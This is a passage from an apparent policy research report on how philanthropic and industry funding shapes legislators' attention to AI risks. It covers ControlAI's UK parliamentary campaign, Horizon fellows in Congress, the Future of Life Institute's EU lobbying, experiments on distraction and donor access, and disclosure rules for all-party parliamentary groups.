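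ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than its campaign. Signatories agree that experts have called the risk of extinction a global priority, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. An MP could sign it without thinking extinction likely or wanting a ban. The September 2026 letter, in which more than 70 MPs and peers supported a ban, is a stricter measure of how far opinion had moved.

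Little is public about who funds ControlAI. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the backers. In *ControlAI's 2025 impact report*, its founder Andrea Miotti (2026) describes a team of fewer than 15 people on a small budget, but names no donors and gives no sum. Tallinn is also a large donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021, so he belongs in the borderline category. If ControlAI paid for a parliamentary group's secretariat, the group would have to register it, but the briefings leave no comparable record.

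The timing is some evidence that the campaign changed minds. When it began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Miotti reports more than 110 British supporters by January 2026. Most of the signatures therefore came before the Hugging Face incident in July and the other events that alarmed MPs that summer. The pace then slowed from about eight signatures a month to about five, perhaps because the most receptive members had already signed.

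About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Members who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so this figure doesn't show that a briefing would persuade half of Parliament. ControlAI could test the effect of its briefings by offering them first to a random half of the members it has not yet met, then comparing what the two halves say in debates.

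lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and puts it among the fastest. The comparison flatters ControlAI a little by including devolved legislatures. In Westminster alone it gained about 70 supporters a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate bill, and 87 for the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on the EU. It did so with about three staff working on UK politicians and a subject that few of them knew.

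ControlAI also does legislative work for its supporters, a subsidy of the kind Hall and Deardorff describe. It advised on an amendment, tabled in March 2026, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It also drafted the bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a party conference audience that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the infrastructure to build it and copyright law stands in the way. A lawyer at CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

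ControlAI lists Lord Clement-Jones, who co-chairs the AI group, as a supporter. He has endorsed a campaign on catastrophic risk even though the group has many company sponsors, but his endorsement has not led to a session on the subject in the group's programme.

### Horizon's fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work for a year or two in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows non-profits to cover such salaries. Open Philanthropy gave $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, before Horizon was a separate organization. Horizon received $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024, according to US tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Of this, $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 almost $11 million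 came through two charities that manage money for individual donors, and their filings do not show which donors gave it. Horizon says it takes no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs.

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Chuck Schumer with the AI Insight Forums. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for developers of advanced AI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows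 came from.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct them to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This suggests that the programme may have attracted people with similar concerns without requiring applicants to hold them. Zwetsloot also said Congress needed in-house experts partly so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it, and that he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary.

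The Senate forums are a partial test of the fellows' influence, since three of the four organisers had Horizon fellows. Most of the sessions were about near-term harms, so if the fellows were trying to push those harms off the agenda, they failed. They may still have got catastrophic risks onto an agenda that would otherwise have left them out, but nobody can tell without knowing what the same offices would have planned without fellows. That Congress ended without passing a licensing law.

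Open Philanthropy's larger grants probably had more effect on the executive branch. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million from the center's launch in 2019 to 2021, and in 2023 it gave the think tank RAND $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity. In October 2023, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told staff that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming presidential order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. President Biden's order on AI, issued that month, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. RAND denies that any funder influences its findings.

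### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit with staff who work on EU policy, is the clearest case of a philanthropically funded group lobbying on a specific law. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million. Musk is also a borderline case because he now owns an AI developer, although he founded it years after his gift.

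The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which the original proposal had left out. FLI had influenced some of the Act's most disputed parts, and Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side, according to a November 2022 Politico article summarised by NEWS.am. The article appeared days before ChatGPT was released and made GPAI famous. The subject was therefore already on the agenda, and FLI deserves some of the credit.

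Attribution is still difficult because other groups asked for the same thing. In 2023, researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere published a brief arguing that the Act must not exempt general-purpose models. It had over 50 signatories, according to MediaWell. These critics focused on near-term harms, and several of them distrust talk of extinction, but on this question they and FLI were effectively allies.

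The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did not get everything it wanted. For the final negotiations, FLI (2023) recommended how to define general-purpose models, who along the supply chain should be responsible for them, and when an outside body should assess them. The adopted Act lets developers evaluate their own models. FLI was still working on the details in 2026, when it commented on how the Commission should run evaluations and enforcement (*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, 2026).

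### Money for work on present harms

Foundations also fund the groups that concentrate on near-term harms. The Nuffield Foundation, whose endowment came from a British car manufacturer, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 with £5 million over five years. The Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported the AI Now Institute in New York, and Ford and the Open Society Foundations have supported European Digital Rights (EDRi). In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on people. That is several times what Open Philanthropy had given by 2023 to the Washington bodies described above.

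Endowments of this size almost certainly include shares in technology companies, so the borderline category is useful only where a donor's stake is large and direct, as with Moskovitz and Tallinn.

The APPG on the Future of Work is the nearest British counterpart to the AI group. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, runs its secretariat. The institute's *APPG on the Future of Work* lists six recent areas of focus. Four count as near-term harms under the coding rule: algorithmic management, worker voice, the effect on creative industries, and data rights at work. The remaining two, on skills and on good work and industrial strategy, are mostly coded "other", with at most one point for the innovation framing. Near-term harms therefore account for 67 per cent, against 49 per cent in the AI group's latest programme, and catastrophic risks account for none.

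The figures are what one would expect if the secretariat's interests shape the agenda. Selection explains them equally well, since MPs who care about working conditions may be more likely to join a group on work. The page names no funders for the group, and neither does the AI group's current register entry.

### Do these donors have something to sell?

Critics of the catastrophic-risk donors point to their ties with AI companies, and Politico listed many of these ties. Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy officer, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, and Matheny of RAND joined the trust that helps oversee the company.

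Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the money for OpenAI was a grant for safety work and that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. That removes the motive of personal gain, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic prospers.

The more important issue is whether the donors' policies help the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few companies could cope with licensing, which would entrench them. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on the richest firms and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. Both effects are possible, depending on where the rules set the threshold. The companies' behaviour doesn't suggest that the donors are simply acting on their behalf. In 2023 Altman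 supported licences while Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed them, so the two companies closest to Open Philanthropy disagreed about the central proposal. Google and Microsoft opposed FLI. ControlAI wants to ban what several companies are trying to build, and if it succeeded, Tallinn's investment in Anthropic would presumably lose value.

The ties may matter more for what donors decline to fund. In the effective altruism forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a commenter cited the campaigner Holly Elmore's claim that many of the movement's institutions would not pay for public advocacy of a pause in AI development, for fear of losing influence. The Future of Life Institute has stated in *About us* that it "works closely with leading AI developers" when preparing its policy positions. A funder that wants to keep access to companies could avoid the proposals they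 dislike most, much as a secretariat could avoid topics that would annoy its sponsors. ControlAI's existence shows that some donors will pay for such proposals anyway.

The other complaint is that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that Congress would deal with AI once and then move on, so a mistaken focus would have serious consequences. A RAND spokesman thought that analysts could discuss both kinds of risk at once. Raji considered the groups focused on present harms badly outmatched, although several of them, including Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, had held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023.

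### Sums, access and attention

Philanthropic donors spend much less than industry on reaching politicians, but in some places the gap is smaller than one might expect.

| | Philanthropic side | Industry side |
|---|---|---|
| Running a UK parliamentary group | About £70,000 a year (future generations) | £90,001–91,500 (AI group, 2024–25) |
| AI-related meetings with UK ministers, late 2024 to end of 2025 | About 1 (ControlAI) | At least 530 |
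| Money in Washington | About $120m over five years (Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and the first fellows) | Almost $130m in 2025 alone (AI-related lobbying) |

The last row compares different activities, since a grant to a think tank buys research, some of it on subjects other than AI. The comparison also depends on the year. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic together reported only about $540,000 in federal lobbying, so Open Philanthropy was then spending far more in Washington than the specialist developers, though not more than the large technology companies. A Horizon fellow costs about $128,000 a year in pay and health support, based on the terms the Horizon Institute for Public Service advertised in 2025. OpenAI spent enough on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 to fund eight fellows for a year.

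Election spending is harder to classify as philanthropic or industry-funded. In July 2026, Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, launched a $15 million project aimed at Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic has given Public First Action $20 million, so the group's funding is not purely philanthropic.

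Industry's advantage is greatest with ministers. In AI meetings at the department responsible for the technology, lgonza counts 8.7 industry voices for every non-industry voice. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry organisations combined had 28. French, German and Italian officials also met industry representatives in October 2023, during the last stage of the AI Act. Afterwards the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that included general-purpose AI, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

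ControlAI approached mostly backbenchers, and they were the ones who began paying more attention. In October, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed its statement, was planning to use a Commons debate to call for binding rules and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). The debate was announced the following month as the first in the Commons on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). By then, however, AI agents had attacked government systems in several countries and an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about extinction, so the campaign does not explain all the interest. Legislators in the United States also introduced a bill against superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

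Parliament still paid attention to near-term harms during this period. Within days of the letter on superintelligence, the joint committee on human rights demanded a comprehensive AI bill, according to The News International's *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (2026). One committee report is weak evidence that concern about superintelligence does not crowd out concern about near-term harms, and experiments can test this more directly.

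## Experiments, public comments and lessons from other industries

Registers and lobbying filings show who paid and whom they met, but not what legislators would otherwise have thought about. Experiments come closer to showing this because they randomly assign who receives a message or request, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from that message or request. Researchers have used them to study whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and whether money gets people a meeting with senior politicians. Studies of US regulators and of the drug and sugar industries add evidence about organisations that take company money.

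### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, the first and last with Americans and the second with equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Each participant read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

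Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much reading the existential headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

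| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not comparable | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not comparable | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not comparable | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not comparable | +0.36 | +0.07 |

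The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently make them worry less about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in May, which only just missed the usual threshold for significance. The June experiment repeated the question with more people and found a small rise instead. Every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

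Hoes and Gilardi did not test legislators, and rating risks in a survey differs from setting a forum's agenda. A respondent can give every risk a high score, but a parliamentary group with six sessions a year has to leave some out. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the risks, which is closer to choosing an agenda, but the main findings rest on the ratings. Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

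*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. The best example in the EU material is the Code of Practice, whose drafters made discrimination an optional risk to assess and kept a compulsory list of mostly catastrophic risks. In contrast, the Senate's AI Insight Forums included a session on doomsday but still spent most of their time on near-term harms.

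*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the reasoning behind the distraction hypothesis. One version holds that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from current harms. The paper argues that the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the worry about existential risk. It accepts that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk made those executives prominent. The paper examines the logic of the hypothesis and does not measure attention.

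Extinction might also be a poor subject for companies that wanted to distract the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy organisations, found in message tests that concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death and see little connection between extinction and their own lives. Politicians may react differently in a private briefing, since ControlAI persuaded more than 90 members of the British Parliament to sign a statement that mentions extinction.

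There is less evidence on what legislators believe. A House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term security risks the committee named included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. It thought catastrophe less likely but could not rule it out. So at least some legislators already knew the argument that extreme fears can be a distraction, which might make them harder to distract. But members negotiate a committee report after hearing witnesses, and the report doesn't show how many of them privately agreed with it or which witnesses persuaded them.

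Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler, Kevin Wei and Baobao Zhang surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, along with some benefits, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Such officials are presumably more open to whoever offers to brief them. However, the findings may not apply to members of Congress or Parliament, and an opinion survey can't show where the opinions came from.

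### Does money open doors?

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted members of the House of Representatives to support a ban on a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman grouped the offices in threes by similar voting records and districts, then picked one from each group at random. The emails to those 64 offices described the visitors as campaign donors, while the emails to the other 127 called them constituents and did not mention donations.

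Revealing the donations made little difference to whether a meeting took place. Offices agreed to 48 per cent of the requests from "donors" and 43 per cent of those from "constituents", a gap that could easily be chance. Revealing the donations had a much larger effect on whom the visitors met. The donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in 8 of the 64 offices (12.5 per cent), and the constituents in 3 of the 127 (2.4 per cent). A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times, but with only 11 such meetings, the true effect could be much smaller or larger than fivefold.

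The experiment shows that money can win attention from senior people, but not that the attention changes policy. Nine legislators signed up to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, but that is too few to tell whether the attention had an effect. It is also unclear why offices favored donors. They may have hoped for donations, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue.

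The result applies more directly to Washington, where AI companies and investors give heavily to political groups, than to a British parliamentary group. Deloitte paid the AI group's secretariat, not any MP's campaign. The payments came with a seat on the advisory board, so Deloitte did not need an MP's office to notice them.

In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, by contrast, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used public records requests to test municipalities in five US states and found no evidence that donors had better access. The two findings are compatible, because officials have a legal duty to answer records requests but can choose whom to meet. Money may matter most where politicians have discretion, as they do when deciding which briefings to attend.

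Access could also affect what legislators' offices believe. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked senior congressional staff to estimate public opinion in their own districts and states on issues such as gun control and climate regulation, then compared the answers with estimates from polling. Staff were often wrong, and those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information had more distorted views of what constituents wanted. Business groups may have misled them, but staff who already held such views may also have preferred to listen to business groups.

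The study did not cover AI, but if the same pattern holds there, a staffer who hears about AI mainly from companies might underestimate how many voters want protection from deepfakes or unfair hiring software. That would reduce attention to near-term harms even if the staffer's own opinions stayed the same.

### Do funded organisations echo their funders?

A company's argument may carry more weight if an apparently independent organisation makes it too. US federal rulemaking is a good place to test this, because agencies must normally publish proposed rules, invite written comments and consider them before deciding. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies. Its sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had commented at least once.

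A nonprofit was 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if it had received money from the company's foundation that year or the year before. This could reflect selection, since a drug company's foundation gives to health charities, and the company and the charities would both comment on health rules even without the donations. Bertrand and colleagues therefore made increasingly strict comparisons.

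| What the comparison allows for | Rise in the chance of commenting on the same rule after a grant, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The year only | 1.17 |
| Also how active each company and each nonprofit is | 0.73 |
| The usual behaviour of each company–nonprofit pair, and the year | 0.13 |
| Also changes in each organisation's activity from year to year | 0.08 |

The third row compares each pair with itself, in years with and without a recent grant. The 76 per cent figure comes from this row and is relative to the average chance of such a match in any year, which was only 0.175 per cent. Shared interests, such as those of a drug company and a health charity, can produce this result only if they change at about the time of the grant. Bertrand and colleagues also checked grants made in the year after the comments. If shared interests fully explained the result, later grants should predict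 the comments just as well as earlier ones, but in the strictest comparison they did not.

The association is almost 90 per cent smaller in the third row than in the first. Simply counting funded organisations that speak on the same subjects as their funders would therefore greatly overstate the effect of a new grant. But the stricter method could miss some real influence. If a company gives to the same charity every year, there is no year without a grant to compare with, so the method counts any steady effect on the charity as part of the pair's usual behaviour.

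Bertrand and colleagues then used software to compare the wording of comments. After a grant, a nonprofit's comments became more like the company's by 6.1 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much such scores vary. The change is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than for joint commenting because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level. A check on tone found no sign that the nonprofits were using similar words to argue against their donors, or that their tone had moved closer to the donors'.

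The agencies seemed to pay more attention to companies whose grantees had also commented. The wording of their explanations of final rules was 16 per cent of a standard deviation closer to those companies' comments, and agencies that usually name commenters cited the companies about a third more often. These results hardly changed after allowing for direct lobbying. However, an agency may discuss a comment at length in order to reject it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 854 later rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

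Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Nonprofits may change what they say in return for money, or companies may pay nonprofits that already agree with them to speak up more often. The second explanation is close to Hall and Deardorff's idea of lobbying as a subsidy. It is less troubling, but officials who don't know about the grant may still take the nonprofit's comment as independent support. The business school Chicago Booth quotes the researchers as calling such grants "virtually undetectable" without detailed records.

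Companies' grants to nonprofits that commented on the same rules as they did came to roughly $250 million a year, nearly half of what the companies spent lobbying the same agencies. Not all of that money was political. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) that about 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving might be politically motivated, which is still 2.5 times what the companies gave to candidates through their political action committees.

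The pattern is relevant to AI think tanks and parliamentary secretariats because they are also intermediaries that take company money. But officials must consider the written arguments in public comments, whereas forums mostly choose speakers, whom legislators can ignore. The firms were also very large, with foundations that often gave to many causes, unlike the consultancies and law firms that have supported the British AI group.

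### Who brings evidence to AI regulators

Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from US agencies. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. These findings run counter to the fear among the industry's critics that companies would overwhelm regulators with technical material.

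Companies were also no more likely than most others to cite themselves, and about half of their comments did so. Just 38 organisations (13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) made 55 per cent of all self-citations. However, 64 per cent of companies' citations of their own research papers were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities. Preprints are normal in AI research, and Tran and colleagues present this pattern as a subject for further study.

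The finding makes one kind of capture less likely but does not rule out the kind that Bertrand and colleagues describe. Tran and colleagues classified commenters by type of organisation and did not look at who funded them. A think tank that takes money from Google would count as civil society, and its citations would make the evidence look more balanced than it was. Researchers could check this by matching the 2,664 comments with grant records, although many AI companies give directly instead of through a foundation that reports each grant. Tran and colleagues also did not test whether the evidence affected any regulator's decision, and many of the proposals have not yet led to rules.

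The study also suggests a possible division of labour within industry. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as companies did, and government documents more than twice as often. A legislator who hears from both might reasonably find the association more authoritative, even when both represent the same interests.

### Drug companies and Britain's health groups

The closest parallel to the AI group comes from British health policy. Rickard and Ozieranski (2021), in *A hidden web of policy influence*, found that 146 all-party parliamentary groups on health registered about £7.3 million in outside support between 2012 and 2018. Thirty-five drug companies gave £1.2 million of this, or 16.6 per cent, to 16 groups. The groups on cancer and on health received more than half of the companies' money.

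Rickard and Ozieranski also found that 50 groups received a total of £986,000 from patient organisations that had themselves taken drug company money. Adding this to the companies' own payments gives £2.2 million, or 30 per cent of all the support, across 58 groups. This figure may overstate the companies' contribution, because it counts the whole of a charity's payment even if drug companies supplied very little of its income. The National Autistic Society, for example, gave about £45,000 to the autism group but had received only about £2,400 from drug companies. The 16.6 per cent that came directly from companies is a better guide to what they paid for, and 30 per cent is an upper limit on the share their money might have reached.

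Drug companies seem to have concentrated on funding the secretariat, which shapes a group's programme. When outside donors paid someone else to provide a service to a group, the service was mostly a secretariat, and drug companies contributed to 37 of these 65 secretariat arrangements. As with the AI group, the register did not give each joint sponsor's payment, so Rickard and Ozieranski had to assume equal shares.

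The All-Party Parliamentary Health Group received about £59,000 a year from drug companies, in 2018 prices. The AI group received a secretariat worth over £90,000 in 2024–25, though some of its funders were universities and public bodies. Influence in health policy therefore does not seem to require much more money than AI sponsors have already spent.

Rickard and Ozieranski then examined 31 publications by the five groups that had received the most drug company money. Seven named outside contributors from drug companies, and 19 of the 28 contributions came from companies that had paid the group concerned. In one inquiry, AstraZeneca raised access to cancer drugs, and in another, three companies argued for charging different prices in different countries. Companies that had paid the groups were therefore common among those the groups heard from, as they were at the AI group's session on privacy.

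This does not show that companies got a hearing because they paid. Companies that make cancer drugs have a reason both to support a cancer group and to answer its questions, and nine of the contributions came from companies that had not paid. Rickard and Ozieranski did not compare the funded groups with unfunded ones, or a group's reports before and after it gained a sponsor. They left any effect on legislation to later research. They showed that the arrangement exists and is fairly common, but not that MPs would have discussed different subjects without it.

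### How the sugar industry redirected a research programme

The sugar industry offers better evidence of a change in official attention, because researchers have read its private papers. A 2015 study by Cristin Kearns, Stanton Glantz and Laura Schmidt describes how the industry prepared for a programme to eliminate tooth decay, which the US National Institute of Dental Research launched in 1971. The industry could no longer plausibly deny that sugar causes decay, so it promoted remedies that would not require anyone to eat less sugar. It funded research on enzymes to break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against decay, built relationships with the institute's leaders, and submitted a report on what the programme should study.

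Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt found that 78 per cent of the industry's submission reappeared in the institute's first call for research proposals. The priorities left out research that might have threatened sugar sales. Some government scientists may have favoured enzymes and vaccines anyway, so the overlap does not prove that the industry caused every choice. But the private papers show what the industry wanted before the call was issued, and the official text closely matched it. Public records on AI rarely include both what the industry wanted and the official text that followed.

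The list of remedies changed, but the industry did not try to stop officials from talking about tooth decay. A count of agenda topics would have shown plenty of attention to the harm. Researchers who study AI forums would miss a similar change unless they recorded the remedies that speakers recommend.

More recent cases involve organisations outside the industry. Bertrand and colleagues recount how an American association of children's dentists described soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay, then called the evidence "unclear" after a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation. A judge who struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks in the 2010s cited briefs from two civil rights organisations that had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. Their argument that the ban would hurt minority communities most may have been sincere. Neither case shows what the organisations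 would have said without the money.

The studies that best isolate cause and effect were mostly done in the settings least like AI policy forums. The study of the most similar forums cannot separate the forums' influence from selection in who took part.

| Study | Design | Strength as evidence of cause | Relevance to AI forums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Survey experiments with 10,800 members of the public | High for the effect of reading headlines | Medium: the right subject, but not legislators |
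| Kalla and Broockman | Field experiment with 191 congressional offices | High for access, though the size is uncertain; none for policy | Medium: real legislators, but campaign donors instead of sponsors |
| Jenkins and colleagues | Field experiment using records requests | Found no effect on access | Low: officials had little discretion |
| Bertrand and colleagues | The same companies and nonprofits compared over time | Fairly high for joint commenting, lower for content | Medium: funded intermediaries, but regulators as the audience |
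| Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt | Private industry papers compared with an official text | Medium: clear intent and close wording, no comparison group | Medium: an agenda changed, but a research agency's |
| Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes | Survey of senior congressional staff | Low to medium: staff choose their sources | Medium: the right audience, other subjects |
| Rickard and Ozieranski | Payments to 146 parliamentary groups, with a review of publications | Low: no unfunded comparison | High: the same kind of forum, under similar rules |
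| Tran and colleagues | Citations in 2,664 comments on AI | None for funding, which they did not test | Medium: the right subject, but regulators as the audience |

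## Which safeguards work

Legislatures have responded to sponsored access mostly by requiring disclosure of the funding. They have also barred some funders, set rules for expert panels and paid for their own advice. Nearly all the evidence on these safeguards is about whether people comply with them, not whether they change the mix of risks legislators hear about.

### Disclosure in Westminster

The Commons Committee on Standards began examining APPGs in October 2020. It later warned that they could become "the next great parliamentary scandal", because companies might in effect buy access to politicians. In April 2023 it proposed two tiers of rules, which the House approved that July. Every group must publish a yearly statement of income and spending and answer requests for information within 28 days. A group that receives more than £1,500 in outside support in a year must also publish an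 annual report. At least eight parliamentarians must attend its annual meeting, chaired by someone from outside the group, and its four officers share liability for breaches. The committee thought groups without outside money posed little risk.

The rules took full effect on 31 March 2024, except for a limit of six officerships per MP, which applied from the next parliament. mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) recorded an immediate fall in the number of groups, and later registers show a partial recovery.

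| Date | Registered groups | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2024 | 722 | Last register under the old rules |
| 8 April 2024 | 444 | New rules in force |
| Mid-May 2024 | 535 | Some groups had re-registered |
| End of May 2024 | 553 | Parliament dissolved for the election |
| 28 August 2024 | 34 | Groups had to form again |
| 9 October 2024 | 138 | Three months after the election |
| October 2025 | About 441 | Over a year into the new parliament |

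The figure for the end of May is ten higher than the one in the King's College London guide. The last figure combines the groups whose membership lists mySociety found online with those it had to ask for their lists.

Part of the first fall was only paperwork. mySociety's *some APPGs are back* (2024) reports that 86 of the groups that vanished in April had returned by May. The election explains the collapse that summer, but the new rules probably slowed the recovery, since 355 groups existed in February 2020, about two months after the previous election. mySociety's *More than 90% of APPGs have disappeared* (2024) pointed to the limit of six officerships per MP and to the small number of opposition MPs, since each group must have an opposition MP or peer as an officer. But the 121 Conservative MPs could fill 726 posts, more than enough for every group, so the shortage was of MPs willing to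 use one of their six places on a minor subject.

The rules hurt small charities. Julie Wootton, who chairs a charity for people with a rare genetic condition, told PoliticsHome that a 74-page document on the rules had been "very difficult" to manage. The British Liver Trust had to start again because none of its parliamentary members had been re-elected. The Labour MP Sharon Hodgson thought some of the groups the committee had meant to curb had survived while smaller ones had gone. One MP had warned in the Parallel Parliament's *All-party Parliamentary Groups Debate* (2023) transcript that the rules would deter groups for some good reasons and some unintended ones. A well-funded secretariat can spread the paperwork over several groups, so a fixed administrative burden favours groups with sponsors.

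Enforcement has been weak. In 2025 mySociety emailed 236 groups to ask for the membership lists that the rules require them to supply, and 94 never replied, according to mySociety's *New on TheyWorkForYou*. Some groups also charge outside organisations for membership. The group on events offered membership, along with the chance to influence policy, for £1,500 plus VAT. That fee does not exceed the register's threshold, so a group could collect £30,000 from 20 such members without naming any of them.

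A forum can follow the new rules and still disclose less about who pays for it. The AI group's entry listed 19 payers in October 2024, but its 2026 entry lists none.

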